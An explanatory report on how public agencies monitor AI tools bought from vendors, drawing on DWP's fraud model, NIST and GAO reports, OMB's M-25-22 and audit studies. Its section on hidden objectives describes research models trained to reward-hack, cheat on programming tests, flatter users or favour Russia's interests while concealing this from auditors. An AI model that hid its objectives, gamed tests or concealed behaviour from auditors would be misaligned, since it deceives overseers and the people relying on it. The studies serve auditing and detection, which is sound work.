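# How public agencies monitor the AI tools they buy, and what happens when the tools fail

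## What an agency must know to monitor an AI tool it has bought

Public agencies use artificial intelligence to flag suspicious benefit claims, search police photographs for a face, assess storm damage from aerial images and answer questions from staff. They build few of these tools themselves. A company, the vendor, trains a model, sells the agency access to it, and usually keeps the model, the examples it learned from (its training data) and the logs of its output. The agency decides what to do with the output and answers to the public for the result. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress.

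An agency can test a tool before using it, but a good result does not guarantee that the tool will work well in practice. After careful testing of Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation, the City of Amsterdam wrote in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose applications better than a staff member could. When the city then tried the model on live applications, officials found that it still fell short on both fairness and effectiveness, according to an account from the Pulitzer Center.

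Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a tool's behaviour and effects once it is in real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, describes the aim as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and spotting new risks. The survey also lists the information needed, including data on how people use the model and the applications built on it, and records of impacts and incidents.

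The fullest account of why monitoring is hard is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 people from universities, industry and civil society, and one with 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations are anonymous and near-verbatim, from notes. The report focuses more on generative AI, which writes text or makes images, though its authors consider the ideas relevant to other machine learning.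 It is useful for learning what practitioners find difficult, but it is a poor guide to how often each difficulty occurs.

### Six things to monitor

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, and one British tool can illustrate all of them. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people who have applied for Universal Credit, a state benefit, and need money before their first payment. A model scores each request for risk of fraud, and a member of staff reviews the risky ones and decides. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, lists no third party. The department therefore has no vendor to deal with, so the tool is a useful example of what an agency can do alone. DWP is now testing another model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

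*Functionality* monitoring checks whether the tool still works as intended. DWP compares the requests its model flags with a random control group, and retrains the model if performance drops significantly. *Operational* monitoring checks the systems the tool runs on. DWP's benefit system calls the model in real time, so somebody has to watch for slow or failed calls.

*Human factors* monitoring covers how people and the tool work together. A caseworker who knows that a model flagged a claimant may find reasons to agree with it. DWP mixes flagged requests with control cases and does not tell the caseworker that a model produced the referral, so any difference in decisions between the two groups is more likely to reflect the claims themselves. *Security* monitoring checks for attacks and misuse. The obvious attack on a fraud tool is for an applicant to work out what the model flags and misstate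 their circumstances to avoid it.

*Compliance* monitoring checks the tool against laws and rules, and an outside body may do it. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for citizens' rights, looked into possible discrimination by nationality in the handling of advances. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the watchdog sought assurance from DWP and closed the matter with no further action. The last category, *large-scale impacts*, covers effects that spread well beyond a single decision. When DWP's model flags a request and staff then approve it, the median payment arrives one day later than an automatically approved one. Nobody would log that delay as an incident, but it may still matter across thousands of people short of money.

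### Counting the errors

Most of any monitoring programme depends on a table with four cells. Suppose a tool like DWP's scores 10,000 requests in a month, and 500 of them are fraudulent. These numbers are illustrative, not DWP's.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 850 (false alarms) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 350 (misses) | 8,650 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

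A false alarm is a case the tool wrongly flags, which here means an honest person waits while staff check the claim. A miss is a case the tool should have flagged but did not. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, here 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. Recall is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 150 out of 500, or 30%.

Changing the threshold, the score above which the tool raises a flag, tends to improve one measure and worsen the other. If the agency lowers it until the tool flags 2,000 requests, the tool might catch 220 frauds. Recall rises to 44% and precision falls to 11%. To set the threshold, the agency has to judge how much trouble to honest claimants it will accept to catch a fraud, which it can't determine by measurement alone.

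Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If the tool gives each request in a batch a 10% risk of fraud, about 10% of them should turn out to be fraudulent. A tool can rank requests in a sensible order and still be badly calibrated, which matters when staff read the score as a probability.

Filling in the table requires knowing which requests are fraudulent. This knowledge, called the ground truth, has to be established independently of the tool's output, and getting it is usually the expensive part. DWP counts a flag as correct when a caseworker denies the payment. That is a workable substitute, but if the caseworker wrongly denies an honest claimant, DWP still counts the flag as correct.

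Missed fraud is even harder to count, because staff have no reason to look at requests the tool passed. A random control group lets the agency estimate how much fraud there is. If caseworkers find fraud in 5% of randomly chosen requests, about 500 of the 10,000 requests are fraudulent, and an agency that has confirmed 150 knows it is missing most of them.

The control group also supplies a baseline, the measured performance or data pattern against which the agency compares later results. DWP reports that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than the random group. The tool in the table has the same advantage, since 15% of its flags are correct against 5% for random selection, yet 85% of its flags are false alarms. If a fifth of requests were fraudulent, the same ratio would mean that 60% of flags were correct. The ratio shows that the model beats chance,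 but not how many honest people it flags or how much the tool is worth. DWP told a parliamentary committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. By comparison, the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25 alone.

An overall figure can also hide a group for whom the tool works badly. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model flagged each group with how often caseworkers confirmed the flags. The model flagged claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of those flags proved correct. It also flagged the older age groups more often, but a smaller share of those flags proved correct. It flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and caseworkers confirmed about the same share of flags for both. DWP decided to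 keep the model running and retrain it.

### When a tool gets worse

A tool can lose accuracy even if no one changes it. This is called drift, and its two forms need different checks.

The cases a tool handles sometimes change. A large employer may close, so that thousands of people who have never claimed before apply at once, or a model trained to recognise storm damage in one region may be used on houses in another. GAO reports that officials at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency expected a tool they had bought to make errors when it was used in a different region. An agency can often detect such a change by comparing this month's inputs with the baseline, before it knows whether any of the outputs were right.

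A change in the fraud rate can be much harder to see. If the rate falls from 5% to 2% while the tool in the table still catches 30% of frauds and wrongly flags about 9% of honest requests, precision drops from 15% to about 6%. The ratio to random selection stays at about three, so an agency that watched only the ratio would not notice the drop.

In the other form of drift, the cases look the same but the right answer changes. For example, fraudsters adopt a story that used to be typical of honest applicants, or a new law extends eligibility to people the old one excluded. An agency can detect this only with fresh ground truth, not by comparing inputs. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that ground truth is often late, costly or unavailable after deployment.

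A vendor's update can look like drift to the agency, even though the change is in the tool rather than the world. A new version may rank cases differently, or spread its scores so that the old threshold flags twice as many people. Workshop attendees complained about keeping up with "rapid releases from vendors". In principle, an agency can simply run a fixed set of cases through each version and compare the outputs. Officials at the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, told GAO that they run leading AI models through a set of tests over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their higher prices. But an agency has to know that a new version has arrived. If the vendor changes the model without saying so, staff who see a jump in flags cannot easily tell whether the claimants or the software changed.

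### From knowledge to monitoring

One common explanation for why agencies miss an AI tool's failures is that they know too little about its training data and behaviour. On this view, an agency needs a baseline to tell bad performance from normal performance. It also needs a record of the tool's output in each case and ground truth to compare it with. Because it cannot check every case, it needs some idea of where the model is likely to fail. That idea depends partly on the training data, which the vendor holds. Without that data, the agency may check the wrong cases and let the failure continue.

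The argument is strong. Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 applicants in the table are self-employed, and that the tool flags 200 of them, 10 correctly. Precision is then 5% for the self-employed and 17.5% for everyone else, but the monthly report still shows an overall figure of 15%, which looks acceptable. If the agency had known that the training data contained hardly any self-employed people, it would have known to check the results for this group. It could also have found the problem by breaking down its results by type of work, if it had thought to do so and had the information. The value of the explanation depends on how often agencies can find problems from their own results in this way.

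NIST's workshops only partly support this. Rao and colleagues list a "lack of direct visibility into model properties", including data use, model components and model reasoning, among the gaps that affect every kind of monitoring. But the attendees they quote there mostly complained more broadly that they could not tell what outside providers' applications would do with their data, or whether those applications deserved trust. One spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring". The specific evidence on training data comes from the research literature, where teams in one exercise tried to detect a model's hidden objective and the team without access to the data failed.

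Attendees also lacked agreed standards for monitoring, good ground truth, qualified staff and money, and they were unsure who should act on a problem once somebody had found it. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, includes the difficulty of hiring and training experts among its highlights but leaves out visibility into model properties. The highlights are only a sample, so this is only weak evidence against treating the training data as the obvious problem.

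Some of the information needed for monitoring comes from the agency and some from the vendor. Ground truth comes mostly from the agency, since its staff hold the case files and make the final decisions. The agency can also measure its own baseline by trying the tool on its past cases before it signs the contract. US federal guidance, as GAO summarises it, calls for test data that resemble real use and that the vendor cannot access. The agency can save the outputs that appear on its screens, but it may need the vendor for the rest of the record, because scores below the threshold, version numbers and full logs may exist only on the vendor's servers.

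The vendor and the agency each hold part of the knowledge needed to predict where a tool is likely to fail. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes this division in early warning systems that institutions buy to identify struggling students. The vendor knows the model's features, training data and targets, the institution knows its students, and the contract keeps each party's knowledge out of the other's decisions. An agency may also lack data about the people it serves. DWP built its own model but could test only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about the others. Access to the training data would not have supplied the missing answers.

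An agency needs the vendor to explain how the model was developed, but vendors do not reliably do so when asked. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments asks vendors to fill in. On training data, 22 of the 39 disclosed little or nothing useful; one vendor's answer was "tens of thousands of images". Another 10 named the type of data but rarely which places or people it came from. On performance, 21 sheets reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. The forms are voluntary and many are public, so a vendor may disclose more in private or when a contract requires it.

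## Thirteen US federal purchases and what the contracts allowed agencies to check

Vendors could leave any answer on those FactSheets blank, but a contract can require them to describe their training data and give the agency the right to test the tool for as long as it uses it. An agency that does not ask for these terms before signing may find them expensive or impossible to get later. GAO's April 2026 audit of AI purchases covers 13 cases in which US agencies learned what they had and had not secured.

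### The audit

The auditors chose four purchases each from the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), three from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two from the General Services Administration (GSA). They read 44 contracts and agreements, awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials who ran the programmes. They picked a mix of custom and commercial tools, and of new and finished projects, to get variety, so the 13 cases are not a basis for estimating how common a problem is across government. The audit relies on these documents and interviews and contains no independent measurements of how well any of the tools worked.

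GAO also spoke to officials at the Department of Commerce, mostly about NIST's work. It grouped the most common complaints into six areas that all five agencies recognised. Agencies had trouble finding technical experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, and buying quickly enough to keep up with the technology. They also struggled to define their requirements and put them into contracts, test tools before and after the award, and estimate what they would cost.

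These problems make one another worse. Officials buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims said they lacked the technical expertise to decide how to compare the bids. VA leaders said a conventional contract can take two years to award, which tempts agencies to use existing contracts that others wrote for different purposes. NIST officials said that no well-defined tests suit all AI, so each agency has to devise its own, which also requires experts.

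The six areas do not include ignorance of the training data. This is only weak evidence that such ignorance doesn't explain poor monitoring, because GAO asked about buying AI rather than monitoring it. An agency without a data scientist may also never get as far as asking what data a model was trained on.

Most of the contracts were for services, where the vendor keeps running the model and the agency receives its output. Sometimes the agency had not asked for AI. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. GAO warns that agencies that accept AI this way, without contract terms written for it, run a greater risk of drift and unexpected costs.

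### What FEMA's staff knew about the damage model

The most instructive case is a storm-damage tool bought by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS. The tool used machine learning to judge structural damage from aerial images. FEMA wants to know the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours, according to its *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*, a page in the federal data catalogue. FEMA first used the model in 2022, and after Hurricane Ian it cut the number of structures needing human review from over a million to 77,000, according to OECD's *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*, an entry in a catalogue whose contents OECD does not vet.

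If those figures are right, more than 900,000 structures needed no human review. The tool is meant to save staff that work, but as a result they would not come across most of its errors during their normal duties. They would have to search for errors deliberately, and it would help to know where errors were most likely.

FEMA officials had found that the model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They advised the vendor on improving the model's accuracy but did not document the advice. FEMA then chose to keep the vendor for disaster relief for another 12 months. GAO points out that other FEMA staff using the same contract elsewhere in the country might never learn how reliable the system had been.

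The officials in this case knew enough about the training imagery to predict where the model would do badly, and they had seen one of its weaknesses themselves. They could have passed this on without more access to the vendor's data. If they had written a page listing the regions in the training images, the dwellings the model confused and the version they had used, the next team would have known which buildings to check by hand. The case therefore fits badly with the view that agencies fail to monitor because they know too little about training data.

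However, the officials could make their prediction about new regions only because they knew where the training images came from. The case therefore supports the view that such knowledge is useful, but it also shows that an agency can have it and still not benefit. The evidence is limited. GAO gives no error rates and does not say whether the vendor fixed the problem with dwellings or whether anyone tested the prediction about new regions. There is also no evidence that any disaster victim was worse off as a result.

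FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when the contract was awarded, so officials could not share the model's output with other federal agencies or with the states. They told GAO that sharing it would be important for disaster recovery. Sharing might also have helped FEMA monitor the model, because state and local officials visit damaged streets and could have told FEMA which assessments were wrong.

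In February 2026 DHS officials told GAO that FEMA had retired the AI effort. GAO does not give a reason. FEMA still carries out geospatial damage assessments, according to its June 2026 answers to emergency managers, published by NAPSG Foundation (2026), which do not mention AI. It does so when it expects a request for a disaster declaration or when a region, state or local government asks, and it can assess drone footage that the public has posted on YouTube. If FEMA buys another model for this work, the old one's mistakes will be a good guide to what to test first, as long as someone at the agency still remembers them.

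### Three more purchases

FEMA's other tool in the sample, Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities, used generative AI to help draft hazard mitigation plans. In these plans, local governments set out how they will reduce damage from future disasters. A community needs an approved plan to qualify for some FEMA assistance, and FEMA hoped the tool would make planning less of a burden. FEMA chose two of its regions for the pilot because their communities differed and were at different stages of planning.

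Officials could not award a new contract in time to meet their deadlines, so they placed an order through GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors. This limited the AI terms they could add. They told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. DHS has since retired this tool too.

FEMA could presumably still have read the drafts and recorded their mistakes, since nothing in GAO's account suggests that the contract forbade it. But an agency that finds a mistake this way has to rely on the vendor's goodwill to investigate the cause. The problem may become more common because in 2025 the government began moving more purchasing to GSA and telling agencies to prefer commercial products and shared contracts, the same route that left FEMA without testing terms. Agencies' ability to test what they buy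 will increasingly depend on what GSA negotiates.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) uses Maven, a military programme, to search satellite and aerial imagery for possible targets, which people then assess. NGA officials told GAO that the Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the new capability as fast as possible. Officials found that they could not hold vendors to account for the weekly software deliveries they owed, because the contracts did not define a satisfactory delivery.

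Officials could have measured a model's precision and still had no grounds for rejecting it, because the vendor had never promised a particular figure. NGA is now adding metrics and performance requirements before it awards follow-on contracts. It also gave several vendors small contracts first, so that it could test their products before committing to larger purchases. GAO presents Maven as an example for other agencies, and it is one of the few programmes in the audit that visibly changed its later contracts because of early mistakes.

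The VA's SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses, so that crisis responders could reach them. The VA paid a single vendor to develop it. In January 2023, before the tool went into production, officials retired it because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Agencies should test tools this way, comparing a new one with what they already have before they rely on it.

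But officials did not document what they had learned, although the VA has made several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. A record of which veterans only SoKat identified, and which only the existing tools identified, would have given the next project a baseline. It could also have shown whether the problem was SoKat's model or the survey itself. If at-risk veterans rarely reveal their risk in their answers, a better model will not help much.

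### What the purchasing memorandum requires

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out what federal agencies must put into their AI contracts. Russell Vought issued the memorandum, which officials usually call M-25-22, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI once they have it.

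M-25-22 covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and renewals and extensions after that date. Every contract in GAO's sample is older, so the audit cannot show whether the memorandum solves the problems GAO found.

The firmest rules are about testing. A contract must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the tool's performance and risks, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use test data it has defined itself. These data should be as close as possible to what the tool handles in use, and the vendor should not be able to see them.

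Hiding the test data prevents a vendor from training the model on it, deliberately or by accident. A model trained on the test cases may do well on them and badly on everything else. Suppose FEMA had kept 2,000 aerial images, drawn from ten states, of buildings that inspectors later visited. It could test every competing product on those images against the inspectors' findings before choosing one, repeat the test after each update, and compare the results by state and type of dwelling. FEMA would need access to the tool and time to run the test, both of which vendors are to provide under the memorandum, but not the vendor's training data.

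Hiding the images is hard if the model runs on the vendor's servers, because the agency has to send them there for testing. After the first test, the vendor could have a copy of the images, though not of the inspectors' findings. Vought advises agencies to consider testing products on government systems. Contracts must also permanently forbid vendors to train publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. An agency that cannot host the model itself would have to rely on that clause or keep collecting new test cases.

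Agencies may let the vendor do the testing instead, but they must watch the testing closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. The contract must describe the vendor's test procedures, and it may not stop the agency from disclosing the methods or results internally. The rule doesn't prevent the contract from barring their publication, so the people affected by a tool might never see how it performed.

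The rules for acting on a bad result are less strict. Vought encourages agencies to make vendors correct unacceptable behaviour, meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, and return to the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should consider asking for notice of new AI features. Where practicable, they should decide in advance what would make them stop using a tool. An agency could therefore follow every mandatory rule, find in a quarterly test that an update had made its tool worse, and have no right to the earlier version.

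The memorandum does not apply to national security systems or to intelligence agencies such as NGA, so Maven's officials have to write their own terms. It also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. GSA's maintenance tracker, which came with a chatbot nobody had requested, might qualify for that exemption if it is widely sold and AI is not its main function.

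The table matches the gap in each of the four purchases with the nearest provision.

| Purchase | What the agency lacked | Nearest provision in M-25-22 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA damage assessment | A record of the model's known errors | Sharing knowledge through a government repository | "Should" |
| FEMA hazard planning | Power to make the vendor test after award | Regular evaluation by the agency; regular monitoring by the vendor | "Must" for the agency's right; "encouraged" for the vendor's duty |
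| Maven | Requirements to hold vendors to | Requirements based on performance | "Strongly encouraged", but NGA is exempt |
| SoKat | A record of what the trial had taught | Sharing knowledge through a government repository | "Should" |

The memorandum is weakest on record-keeping, where FEMA and the VA both fell short. Agencies can share only what their staff have written down, and GAO found that none of the four agencies' AI policies required staff to collect lessons from their purchases. GAO recommended that each agency change this, and all four agreed. GAO's web page for the audit lists all four recommendations as open, and GAO says it will update the page once it has confirmed what each agency has done. DHS planned to revise its guidance by July.

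### What vendors disclose, and why they hold back

An agency needs to know about a tool before it can write a useful contract, and at that stage much of its information comes from the vendor. Kuehnert and colleagues tested how much a buyer could learn from this information. Two researchers scored the 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale devised by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, mostly city governments.

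The forms were most helpful on a tool's intended use and its limits. On this, 16 of the 39 earned the top score, so a buyer could often tell whether a product suited the job. It was much harder to tell whether the product worked. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another reported that its tool cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent, which doesn't show whether the reports were good. No vendor gave results on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same cases.

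This makes such figures nearly useless for later monitoring. If an agency buys the tool that scored 90% and finds that it answers 80% of residents' questions correctly, the model may have become worse, or the vendor's questions may have been easier. The agency cannot tell which without knowing what the vendor tested.

Older research suggests that many agencies never got this information by other means either. For a 2018 study described by Kuehnert and colleagues, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies. They found that the agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their algorithms, including what data the developers had used to train them. But not every buyer wants those facts. A finance specialist in one city government told Kuehnert's team, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to hear how the product would solve the problem.

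Vendors' most common reason for withholding information was that competitors would read it. Public-records laws can force an agency to release what vendors write, and the coalition publishes many of the forms anyway. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Small firms without lawyers were especially cautious. Vendors regarded their prompts, internal rules and ways of adapting a model as trade secrets, and one called its methods "our edge".

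Other vendors could not answer because many build their products on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and do not know what that company trained it on. A stricter contract with the vendor would not fix this, since the vendor does not have the information. The agency would have to get it from the model's developer, with whom it may have no contract.

These reasons are plausible, but the people who gave them have an interest in the answer, and a vendor whose tool had tested badly would be unlikely to tell an interviewer. Trade secrecy is a better explanation for missing descriptions of training data, which might help a competitor build a similar product, than for missing test results. More than half of the forms gave no results, although an accuracy figure and a description of the test cases would reveal very little about how the product works.

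Vendors' answers also seem to depend on their relationship with the agency. A privacy specialist in one city said a vendor had answered as well as it could because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions were not a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation, then relying on independent audits, trials and tests for the evaluation itself. They recruited their interviewees largely from people active in the coalition, who are probably more willing than most to talk about disclosure, so vendors in general may be more guarded.

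An agency that tests a tool on hidden data can judge its output without learning how the vendor produced it, which avoids much of the argument over secrecy. Such testing works equally well when the vendor doesn't know what went into the model. But the agency still has to choose the test cases and can easily leave out the ones the model gets wrong. A FEMA buyer who knew which regions the training images covered would know to collect test images from the others.

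## Four studies of what can be found and fixed with and without the training data

A buyer who did not know where the training images came from might still find the model's errors by testing it in enough places. Four studies help show how much the training data adds. In one, researchers hid a fault in a language model and asked teams with different kinds of access to find it. In another, researchers tried to make a college's predictions fairer without changing the model. In the third, an auditor examined a Spanish job agency's records without seeing inside its vendor's software. In the fourth, the City of Amsterdam built a welfare model itself and had all the data, but still got results it had not expected.

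*Access Denied* (2025) defines a black-box audit as one in which the auditor can only send cases to the system and analyse the output. A white-box audit gives full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a grey-box audit falls in between. Access to the training data is a separate matter, because a vendor could hand over the weights but keep the examples the model learned from, or describe the examples but keep the weights.

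### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective its users would not want. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores in training even where the scoring is flawed. Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could reach the model only through an API, the connection a vendor's customers use to send text and get replies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) contrast this team with one that had the model's weights and training data and succeeded.

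NIST's report on monitoring cites this exercise in its discussion of visibility into models, but four teams are too few to show whether access determined the result. Only one team had restricted access, and it may have been the weakest team. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The exercise also cannot separate the value of the training data from that of the weights, because the API team had neither.

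The training data was also unusually revealing. Marks and colleagues planted the objective partly by training the model on invented documents about it, so a team that searched the data could read about the fault. A table of past benefit decisions does not describe the faults of a tool trained on it.

Asking better questions may uncover some of the same problems. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess, then set an AI agent to investigate each one with different tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When a second AI wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, the success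 rate rose to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal workings were less effective, and with one of them the success rate fell to 22.3%.

This only slightly weakens the case that the weights were decisive in the earlier exercise. The agent was a small model that often failed to follow up good evidence. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A tool pointed to the format of such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Human teams might have done more with the same clue. No tool helped much against the models that hid their behaviour best, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test access to training data.

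How much access an auditor needs also depends on the fault. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers, in which the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of test cases from 4 to 100 usually cut the error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Letting the auditor see inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's predictions, so seeing more predictions improves the estimate.

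The result was the opposite when the auditor had to detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different case from the one sent. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many cases it sent. Seeing inside the model helped considerably. These were artificial models with five inputs each, so the exact figures will not carry over to a fraud tool. But the result gives an agency a reason to run its test cases itself. If the vendor runs them and sends back yes-or-no answers, the agency has little way of telling whether the answers are real.

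### Adjusting a college's predictions from the outside

Finding a fault is of limited use if the agency cannot correct it. *Fairness Theatre* tested how well a public college in Ontario could correct faults in an early warning system for struggling students by adjusting its output. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica from the records of 168,550 students and treated its internal workings as off limits. The replica predicts at enrolment whether students will finish their programme in the time allowed, and flags those with poor prospects so that an adviser can contact them.

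The researchers measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had kept out of training. Before any adjustment, the replica flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international ones. It missed 44% of the domestic students who went on not to finish, and 56% of the international ones. (The college counts withdrawal, failure and transfer alike as not finishing, so some of these "struggling" students may have been doing well and moved elsewhere.)

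The researchers then applied six adjustments, each of them separately for age, gender and residency:

- *GetFair* tries different cut-offs on the predicted chance of success. It scores each cut-off on a weighted mix of fairness and accuracy and applies the best one to everybody.
- *Decoupled classifiers* fit a small formula for each group that converts the model's score into a new probability, based on past outcomes. A score of 0.6 might become 55% for one group and 65% for another.
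- *Reject option* changes only doubtful cases, those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It marks everyone in a "deprived" group as likely to succeed and everyone else as at risk.
- *Modification with bias scores* estimates how far each prediction adds to the gap between groups, then reverses the worst ones. It looks for the most accurate set of reversals that keeps the gap within a limit, initially five percentage points.
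- *Bias mitigation* trains a stand-in model on the college's own student data. For each student, it changes the group in the stand-in and checks how much the prediction moves. If the prediction moves a lot and the student belongs to an "unprivileged" group, the stand-in's altered prediction replaces the original.
- *Group-balanced conformal prediction* gives each group its own cut-off, set so that the model predicts success for half of each group.

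The table gives the results for residency. The researchers treat a prediction of success as the positive result, so their "false positives" appear here as misses.

| Adjustment | Predictions changed | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
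| GetFair | 942 | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 1,141 | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Bias scores | 76 | 24.4% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation | 706 | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 15,485 | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Bias mitigation did the most obvious damage. The researchers had set it up on the assumption that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one, so it predicted that 706 international students would succeed, which was meant to help them. But a flag brings a student an adviser's help, and the replica already flagged international students less often. The share of struggling international students that the replica missed rose from 56% to 77%. Reject option, which relied on the same assumption, also widened the gap.

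Conformal prediction identified most struggling students, but only by flagging more than half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, that would leave each adviser with about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

The bias-score method gave the clearest example of what the researchers call fairness theatre, in which the figures on a dashboard improve while students are no better off. The replica had wrongly flagged successful men more often than successful women, and the method almost eliminated this gap by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%.

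The study partly supports the conclusion that the college needed the training data. An adjustment to the output cannot tell a struggling student from a successful one if both have the same score and belong to the same group. Someone who could retrain the model might add information that separates them, such as attendance. The researchers showed that adjusting the output works badly, but they did not compare their six adjustments with a retrained model, so the study does not show that fuller access would have worked well.

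Even the vendor would face part of this difficulty. The study's error rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students succeeded. A perfect model would therefore flag 16% of international students and 34% of domestic students, an 18-point gap that is slightly larger than the replica's 16-point gap. Any adjustment that makes the two rates equal must misclassify some students. The study cites a more general proof that when groups succeed at different rates, no method can give them equal flag rates, equal error rates and well-calibrated scores all at once.

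They also argue that a college in this position could not detect a correction aimed at the wrong group. This seems too pessimistic, because they detected it themselves using scores, group labels and outcomes, all of which they list as available to the college. When they reran reject option to favour the group with the lower predicted success, the gap in flag rates fell to 8.6 points, though the tool then missed half of the struggling domestic students. Bias mitigation, rerun the same way, changed nothing. A college that checked its figures before and after each adjustment would at least know which ones were harmful and should be switched off.

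### What five years of records showed in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. An analyst reads a vacancy, chooses keywords and filters, and searches a commercial platform called TalentClue. The analyst then sends the employer a shortlist drawn from the results. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the process from the employer's request to the hiring decision, without access to TalentClue's matching rules.

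The audit used the agency's records of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. Each record showed how far the candidate got, the salary band and the type of contract, and usually the candidate's sex, age and country of origin. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with official figures for Barcelona's workforce, then compared how often different groups reached the shortlist.

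The shortlisting rates varied with the kind of job, although the process looked fair overall. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
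| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio for women fell below 0.8 for mid-salary and full-time jobs, which an audit of the overall hiring figures would have missed. The agency also matched women to lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

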